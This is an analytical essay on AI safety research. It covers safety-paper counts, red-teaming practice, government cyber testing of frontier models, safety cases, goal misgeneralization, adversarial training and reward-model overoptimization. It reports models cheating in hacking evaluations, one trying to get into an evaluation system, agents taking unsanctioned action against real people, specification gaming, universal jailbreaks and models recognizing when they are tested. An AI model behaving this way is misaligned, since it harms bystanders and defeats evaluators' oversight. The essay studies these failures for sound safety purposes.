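In Silva's data, interpretability and related work on understanding models was the largest area of safety research in 2020. In the count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

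The most likely explanation is that the counts differ in which research on attacks they include. Silva classifies attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. In 2020 most research on attacks still concerned images, so most of it fell outside the safety category. But Silva counts interpretability research as safety even when it studies a toy model, as long as it shows something general about how models work. The count of three conferences probably applied a looser rule to attacks, since it found 298 papers on adversarial robustness while Silva found 127 across ten.

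The numbers are also small. Silva's 56% for 2020 is 19 of 34 papers, and the other count includes only 105 safety papers over three years. Reclassifying a few dozen borderline papers could reverse either ranking.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by which other papers they cite, instead of classifying each one. They found eight clusters, totaling 15,197 papers, on robustness, interpretability and learning what people want. Three of the clusters, with 6,154 papers, were about robustness, and one of those three had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. There was very little research in the robustness clusters before 2014, and it began growing quickly around 2017.

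The keyword search for clusters left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning. A topic can therefore be missing from a count of safety research because it is too common. This weakens the argument that a low safety share proves neglect, although many papers that use such a common phrase may mention it only in passing.

### Twenty-eight papers on extreme dangers

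Silva also gave each safety paper one main topic. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about the most extreme dangers:

- 14 on scheming and deception by models
- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities
- 2 on control, which means limiting what a model can do even if it is working against its developers
- 1 on biological risks

That is 1.3% of safety papers and 0.04% of all the papers Silva searched. In the count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, the same four topics accounted for 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4.3%. Part of the gap may come from the extra year, since the conference count includes 999 safety papers from 2026.

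Of all the counts, these figures best support the charge that the field neglects severe failures, but they understate the work on such failures. A paper on attempts to get weapon instructions out of a model would probably count under red-teaming, which has 422 papers. Silva read only titles and abstracts and left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a large part of safety research appears.

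Small categories are also more sensitive to mistakes. When a second language model repeated Silva's first screening, the two models agreed on 98% of papers. The other 2% would be about 1,400 papers, compared with the 8,374 that the screening kept. Errors of that size cannot explain a thirteenfold rise in the safety share, but they could easily change a total of 28.

What counts as severe is in dispute. Silva focuses mainly on harm to Black people, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Silva concludes that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is.

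Silva acknowledges that part of this result comes from the definitions, which place most research on social bias under ethics, and therefore also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract. Of 254 papers about race, only 3 used the language of safety to describe the harm. This shows that researchers treat the two subjects separately, but not that they consider one kind of harm less severe.

In Silva's data, 93.8% of safety papers use automated metrics, while 0.8% use evidence from systems in use and 0.4% audit a system. Few of these papers could show how often a failure happens to real users, or whether anyone changed a product because of it.

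### Sixteen thousand papers on adversarial examples

Work on deliberate attacks is much easier to find. Carlini (2018), whose attacks defeated many published defenses, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. The list had more than 1,000 papers in 2019, according to Carlini's reading guide, and 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda then trained a classifier on the list to continue it, and had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, including 226 from August.

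The combined total is 16,503, more than seven times the number of safety papers in Silva's data. The comparison is loose because the list consists of preprints, while Silva counted only accepted conference papers. The continuation also includes any paper that its classifier scores at 40% or higher. The August entries cover planted backdoors, jailbreaks and a method for protecting copyrighted data, as well as adversarial examples in the usual sense.

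Even with many such papers excluded, the total makes it hard to argue that machine learning researchers ignore worst cases. But it is weak evidence of quality, and Carlini called the original list "unfiltered". A count of papers gives each of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke the same weight as the paper that broke them.

Citations are a rough measure of influence among researchers. ETO reports that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A few famous papers can dominate such an average. Toner and Acharya note that one early paper on adversarial examples had more than 6,000 citations. A citation also shows only that another researcher mentioned the work, not that a company used it to decide whether to release a model.

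### Workshops and conferences

Researchers working on a new topic often meet at workshops before the main conferences have many papers on it. In 2016, the year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, researchers held a workshop at ICML called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, on whether a system that has performed well so far can be trusted in new conditions. The ML Safety Workshop followed at NeurIPS in 2022, a year after *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

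The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) began in 2023 as a separate, peer-reviewed event. It is still small, with 130 papers in Roytburg and Miller's data compared with 15,407 from NeurIPS. SaTML also covers privacy and fairness, which is consistent with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 statement that no peer-reviewed conference was devoted only to AI safety.

By 2026 there were several regular meetings. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists the third Technical AI Safety Conference, a free one-day event in Oxford on May 14, open to people with no research experience. In July the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published the proceedings of its second conference, which included Roytburg and Miller's study.

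This history shows that organizers could find speakers and an audience for a decade, but not that the discussions changed what the main conferences rewarded.

The communities that attend these events also remain separate. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links among researchers with at least two papers in the data joined people in the same category. After they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 89.7%. Researchers who study discrimination against small groups and those who study catastrophic risk both examine failures that an average can hide, but they seldom work together.

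### What researchers say and what their papers value

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority than it does, up from about half in a similar survey in 2016. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents to the newer survey saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

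These answers suggest that most machine learning researchers do not dismiss the worst outcomes, although only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. The question was about what society should prioritize, so a respondent could support more safety research without doing any, and still judge every model by its average accuracy.

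Published papers give some evidence of what researchers reward. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS and recorded the qualities each presented as strengths. Performance was the most common, followed by others such as generalization, efficiency and novelty. Few papers tied their project to a social need, and almost none discussed possible harms.

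The study addresses the charge better than the paper counts do, because it examines work that other researchers chose to build on. But the papers it examines date from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019, before NeurIPS began in 2020 to ask authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and before safety's share of papers grew. "Performance" is also a broad category. A paper that raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 60% to 86% would probably count as valuing performance, just like one that raised average accuracy by half a point.

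## Company practice: red-teaming since 2022

Published papers seldom record how a company tested a model before releasing it. Companies look for severe failures mostly by red-teaming, which means attacking the system on purpose. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games to cybersecurity. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red-teaming unless they had worked in one of those fields.

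### How the practice spread

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues used human attackers instead and published the 38,961 attacks they collected. They tested models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while plain language models, models that were only instructed to be harmless, and models that filtered their own answers did not.

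OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described how more than 50 outside experts had probed the model before its release. That July, leading American companies promised internal and external red-teaming for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promise to models more powerful overall than any already on the market. In August, 2,244 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in the largest such exercise up to then.

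Governments began their own tests at about the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023. In late 2024, it joined its American counterpart in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In a 2024 account of external red-teaming, OpenAI described choosing testers for their expertise, deciding which model version they will see, giving them instructions for recording their findings, and turning those findings into automated tests the company can repeat. OpenAI also acknowledged that the results describe a model at one moment and can go out of date.

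### Duties and promises in December 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Under a voluntary code of practice, which offers one way to comply, companies set out in advance how much risk they will accept and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

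American companies have made promises instead. In May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

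1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Under the accord, models should also not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Shortly before the accord, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed cases in which models went beyond their test environments.

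The accord creates no legal requirements. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep to the schedule and still release a new model before its auditor reports anything.

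### One test from scope to release

OpenAI's Astra models are an unusually well-documented example. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out this level. Under such a rule, the company has to prepare for the danger unless it can show the danger is absent.

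AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, with the safeguards against hacking switched off, so the test measured what the model could do if all of those safeguards failed. The target, Zero Energy, was a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route into the network by itself.

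Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on an easier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

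Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions favored the model, because a setup error gave it a head start and no security team was watching, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A break-in is easier to grade than harmful text, but evaluators also need to check how a model reached its goal, because AISI had reported in July that it found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

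The private firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards by using automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests, and training the model to resist them. It applied stricter rules to accounts that looked risky. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but 91.5% is an average over attacks that the company selected. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts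 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

The tests affected OpenAI's decisions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* reports that the company suspended internal development work that lacked newly required security controls. It then released GPT-6 Astra, and in mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical at launch. The Critical rating changed the conditions under which OpenAI built and sold the models but did not prevent their release.

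### Experts, programs and crowds

Small teams of experts can follow up a strange response and judge whether an answer is actually dangerous, but they can test relatively few prompts. Programs can test far more, but this only helps if another program can recognize the failures. For example, the classifier Perez and colleagues used detected offensive replies fairly easily but was not designed to detect bad medical advice.

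Rando and colleagues reported that people found much stronger attacks on language models than programs did. That advantage may be shrinking. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Public competitions give companies access to the skills and ideas of people they would not think to hire. At DEF CON, participants had 50 minutes each and produced about 17,000 conversations. In a later contest run by the company Gray Swan AI with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 60,000 of them, or about 3%, succeeded. That average understates the risk, because when the researchers reused the best attacks, nearly every agent broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries.

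Having many red-teamers does not guarantee a thorough search. Anthropic invited people to attack a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, and 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That version refused too many harmless questions, so the company revised it and opened a public demonstration in February 2025. Within a week, four of 339 participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because the filters had changed between the two trials, it is unclear whether the second group succeeded because its members were better at finding jailbreaks or because the revised filters were weaker.

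### What the UK institute has found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research into more than 30 systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Under these attacks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Some attacks had become much harder to find. For two leading models released six months apart, AISI timed how long an expert needed to get around the safeguards against biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, using an already public weakness. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

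Time to failure is more informative here than a pass or a fail, since both models failed. But the comparison covers only two models and one subject, biology, which is among the most heavily defended. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to attack on other subjects. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded.

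More capable models were not reliably safer. Using attacks from the public competition, AISI compared models' robustness with their scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. *Safetywashing* similarly found weak or negative correlations between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. According to AISI, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, weak protection against misuse largely reflects a company's priorities, and a company that neglects it can't expect its next model to be better protected just because it is more capable.

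These results are better evidence about access than about harm. As AISI points out, how often a model complies with dangerous requests does not show whether its answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

### What a failed search proves

One successful attack proves that a failure exists, however unusual the attacker. An unsuccessful search proves much less, and how much less depends on its strength. Suppose that before a test there is a probability π that a model has a serious flaw of a certain kind, and that the search would find an existing flaw with probability s. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the flaw is there anyway is

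π(1 − s)/(1 − πs).

With π = 50%, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 9% if the search finds nine flaws in ten, but only to 47% if it finds one in ten. If nobody knows s, a clean result gives no particular bound on that probability.

Evaluators can estimate s by planting flaws and counting how many a separate team finds. AISI did something similar in an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting models that underperform on purpose. The estimate holds only for flaws like the planted ones, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in use. A team's record also matters. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so if the same team failed with the same time and access, that would be meaningful evidence that the safeguards were strong.

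Time and computing power also affect the results. AISI found that raising an agent's computation limit changed its measured ability, including the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy therefore applies only to the budget it had. Even on that budget, ten failures in ten attempts would leave a success rate of up to 26% plausible.

A tester's level of access affects what a red-team test measures. Testing a model with its safeguards off shows the harm it could do if they failed, while testing with them on shows how hard they are to defeat. Neither result is enough to estimate the risk to the public. A tester who can see only the finished product may also miss a weakness that would be obvious to someone who could turn off the filters one at a time.

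Red teams usually test for a list of feared harms, which seriously limits their ability to find black swans. Open-ended tests can still produce surprises. During a 2026 hacking evaluation, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. The agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI admitted that the models acted "to an extent and severity that we did not anticipate", according to CyberScoop. The institute discovered a severe failure that it had not been looking for, but through an accident that exposed outsiders to danger.

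### Whether the results change releases

Besides the restrictions on work with Astra, a few public decisions seem to have depended on tests of this kind. In June 2024 OpenAI postponed a voice feature by a month, partly to improve the feature's ability to detect and refuse certain content and partly to add computing capacity. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Both companies went ahead after making changes.

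These cases show that some companies act on evidence about severe failures, but they are poor evidence of how often, because companies have far more reason to publicize problems they fixed than problems they decided to accept. A test that ends a few days before a launch also leaves little time to do more than adjust filters. OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the end of AISI's test, though it had known since GPT-6 Astra that such a result was likely.

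### Security theater and the reply to it

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed research and recent cases in industry in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found that basic matters, including what red-teaming means and what role it can play in regulation, remained unsettled. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but say that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

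*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes a different criticism, that the exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Red-teaming used to mean questioning a whole plan. A red team taking that approach to a hospital chatbot, for example, would also ask what happens when a tired nurse trusts a wrong answer, a problem that searching for jailbreaks would not reveal.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes more than 100 exercises at Microsoft, acknowledges and responds to the skepticism about current methods. It distinguishes red-teaming from safety benchmarking because testers imitate real attacks on complete products and can discover kinds of harm that no benchmark yet measures. It also accepts that securing a system is never finished, so the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

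This defense works against crimes committed for money, because someone who wants to steal $1,000 will not spend $10,000 on the attempt. It is weaker against attackers who want to cause mass harm and do not care about the cost, and it does not apply to accidents. Feffer and colleagues' criticism is therefore compatible with Microsoft's experience. Red-teaming finds problems worth fixing, but a company tells the public very little if it reports only that it did some.

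### Safety cases

A safety case, like the ones Waymo prepares for its software, is meant to supply the missing upper bound. As AISI uses the term, a safety case covers a system in only one setting, such as a specific training run or release. The company must state a claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so a critic can see which step is weak.

The simplest kind argues that a model is unable to do serious harm. AISI published a template for such arguments about hacking in November 2024. The argument runs roughly as follows:

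1. List the ways in which the model could help to cause severe damage.
2. For each way, choose test tasks that are no harder than the real attack.
3. Show that the model fails the tasks even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it.
4. Conclude that it would also fail at the real attack.

The second step makes a failed test informative, since a model that can't do the easier task presumably can't do the harder one. The third step requires a search of known strength. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy could have supported a limited argument of this kind. Developers can no longer make that argument for its successors and have to argue from the safeguards instead.

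AISI's example of a safety case for safeguards, from May 2025, uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it would take to defeat the safeguards, then estimates how many attackers would give up first. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model for a major attack, 1% of them would persist long enough to defeat the safeguards, and 1% of those would manage everything else the attack requires. The expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year. If defeating the safeguards took ten minutes and half the people persisted, the expected number would be 5 a year.

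The calculation accounts for both severity and rarity, and it ties a red team's result to a decision, because the company can set a maximum in advance and withhold the model if the estimate exceeds it. Its inputs are weak because, although a red team can measure the hours needed to defeat a filter, nobody has good data on how many people want to commit such an attack or how easily they give up. One public jailbreak could also spare all 1,000 people the work of defeating the filter, which would make the separate estimates wrong together. The argument covers only the routes to disaster listed in its first step, so if a critic thinks of another, more testing of the listed routes cannot close the gap.

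## Case studies: whether input attacks bear on AI goals and agency

A safety case based on a model's inability to do serious harm assumes that skilled testers can get the model to try. A case based on safeguards assumes that the model will behave in use much as it did when the red team attacked it. Both assumptions are uncontroversial for an image classifier but harder to defend for an agent that pursues a goal over many steps and can often tell whether it is being tested. Researchers disagree about how much the work on adversarial inputs helps with such agents.

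### Wrong answers and wrong goals

Research on input robustness starts from a correct answer. Given an input x with the answer y, a model f and a set S of permitted changes, the attacker looks for a change δ in S such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y.

People agree that a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, so a single success proves a failure.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that keep their abilities in a new setting but use them for a goal other than the one their training rewarded. The reward was correct, but the agent learned to pursue something that only coincided with it during training. They distinguish this from exploiting a badly specified reward, where the agent scores well while doing something nobody wanted. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly in the new setting even on the reward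 it trained on.

Poor scores can also come from incompetence. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the agent's sequence of states and actions:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The distribution p_agt averages over agents that each pursue some reward R, and p_dev averages over "devices" d that follow a policy without aiming at anything. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low in the new setting and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

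They calculated both quantities in a small grid world. One policy walked reliably to the place where the goal had been during training. The −log p of its path was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation made the path about eight million times as probable. Another policy got stuck when its starting point moved, and the device explanation fitted it slightly better (69, against 72 for the agent). The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and it is hard to say which goals were plausible beforehand.

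Applying the definition also requires knowing the intended goal. In one experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Because the goal in training was always both yellow and a line, neither choice is an error until a person specifies whether they wanted the color or the shape.

### The argument that it is all one problem

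Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, treats catastrophe as a worst-case training problem. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into two difficulties: judging whether a system's actions are good, and avoiding even rare catastrophes. With C as a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe, one way to write the second difficulty is

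min_θ E[ℓ(M_θ(x))] subject to C(M_θ(x)) = 0 for every x.

This formula does not include the cause of the catastrophe. A model might do terrible harm because it misread its input or because it has the wrong goal, but in both cases some input triggers the harm, and an adversary can search for that input. The constraint also requires less than correctness. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains Christiano's idea that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. For example, a useless answer to a strange question would usually be acceptable.

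Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion by considering the training signal. In RLHF, a reward model stands in for human judgment, and a language model trained against it will tend to find responses that the reward model overrates, much as an attacker would. In the comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks argued that models which stand in for human goals must become adversarially robust. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* adds that exploiting such an overseer is part of the training objective. The "adversary" may simply be the algorithm that adjusts the language model's parameters.

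Critics of this view argue that the cause of the failure matters. Developers can often reduce misreadings by making a model more capable, but greater capability makes a wrong goal more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues note that incompetence leads only to accidents, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. To search for bad inputs, researchers must also supply a detector C and a set of situations to search. An agent that recognizes the search may behave well until it ends.

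### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

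A program generated the training levels, which varied in everything except the position of the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze task, however, agents kept heading for the usual corner until the region that could contain the goal was quite large.

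This is good evidence for continuity. The coin's position plays the same role as the water behind a waterbird, and more varied data helps with both. An adversary who could place the coin anywhere would discover the failure almost immediately, but one who could only change each pixel slightly would be searching a set of inputs in which the coin never moves. However, discovering the failure depended on the experimenters knowing what they wanted the agent to collect and thinking of moving the coin.

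It was also hard to tell what the agent had learned to pursue. These agents had a policy that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was coming. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest beside the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made that wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the policy kept moving right, through the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted that it would stop there.

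### How amateurs can beat a superhuman Go program

CoinRun agents are weak, which leaves open whether much stronger systems still have such gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

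The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability remained even in versions of KataGo adversarially trained to defend against the attack.

These attacks are more realistic than changes to pixels, because every move is legal and the attacker has to respond to the defender throughout the game. They show that superhuman average performance does not rule out absurd failures. They provide little evidence about goals, though, because a game of Go has an agreed winner and nothing suggests that KataGo was aiming at anything except winning. This is a failure of capability under Langosco and colleagues' distinction.

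The result matters more for Hendrycks's argument. If a program that evaluates Go positions better than any person still has errors that an optimizer can find and exploit, then a model that evaluates human welfare probably does too. Its judgments also couldn't be checked against a final score, as they can in Go.

### Redwood's injury filter

The nonprofit Redwood Research carried out a direct test of worst-case training that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injury to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which a classifier with 304 million parameters then screened. The goal was for the system never to output a sentence in which a character was injured.

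The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets, mostly from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier passed, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which gave 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which gave 4,904.

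| | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed among random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacks took about twice as long after training, but the failure rate on random snippets did not change. The test was too small to detect a modest improvement, since it recorded only two misses. Of the random snippets the final classifier accepted, about one in 37,000 contained an injury. This rate was low mainly because the classifier rejected any snippet it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. That extremely strict cutoff also excluded roughly a quarter of the harmless snippets. Raters hardly noticed a difference in quality because the system could always generate another sentence, an option that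 a robot in the middle of a task may not have.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research called its original announcement too positive. After the announcement, one researcher needed about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The contractors' instructions had rewarded low classifier scores rather than gruesome injuries, so most of their examples were borderline and the classifier had seldom trained on the worst cases.

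Redwood also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of an attack. It could become more likely to flag text resembling the contractors' work without getting better at recognizing injuries in other text. More generally, adversarial training can remove a hidden behavior in the situations the adversary produces but leave it in place elsewhere.

The team also criticizes its choice of task, because a classifier that misses an injury has usually failed to understand the sentence, and a larger model would make that mistake less often. The catastrophes Redwood worries about require skill, such as breaking into a data center and feeding its operators false information. A model capable of that should also be able to refrain from it, which Redwood considers a core reason for optimism. The project is therefore a poor test of whether worst-case training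 can remove a harmful goal, though it is a fair test of whether such training achieves very high reliability. In this case the training fell well short. Redwood adds that mistakes in its training process could explain the results, so the results do not show that the method cannot work.

### When training attacks its own reward

The best evidence for Hendrycks's argument comes from reward models, the proxies used in RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured what happens when a language model optimizes against one. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold-standard" reward model supplied the labels instead. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score throughout.

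At first both scores rose. Then the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original one, and α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20. By a divergence of 148, the whole gain has disappeared. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress all the way.

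Ordinary training had, in effect, been an adversarial attack on the reward model. The divergence resembles an attacker's budget, and stopping early limits the damage. But only someone with the gold score can see where it peaks. Gao and colleagues built theirs, whereas a developer has to collect new human judgments, which become unreliable when people cannot tell whether the work is good. The curve also averages over responses, so it does not show how bad the worst ones became.

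Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on human preferences and found that the same formula fitted them well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for a known bias toward long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

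Agents now exploit their tests as well as their reward models. In one hacking evaluation that a mistake had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation system. According to AISI, the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flawed tasks slightly more often when they used more reasoning effort, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

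### Models that recognize tests

None of the systems in these experiments had to know that it was in an experiment, but current language models often do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which was which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The researchers chose the questions that drew out the most recognition from each model, so the scores measure how well a model can recognize evaluations when asked, not how often it thinks about tests without prompting.

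A model's ability to recognize tests can badly distort their results even when it is imperfect. Suppose a model misbehaves only when an evaluation seems very unlikely. If it distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89, its scores for the two follow bell curves of equal width, and it mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use, it would misbehave in about 9% of real uses. It would also have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If it passed, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.3%, about a thirtieth of the true rate in real use.

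Evidence suggests that the newest models very often consider whether they are being evaluated. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered this in 96% of cases in one test. That figure alone does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might wonder just as often in ordinary work. It also does not show that the model would have behaved differently if it had not considered the question.

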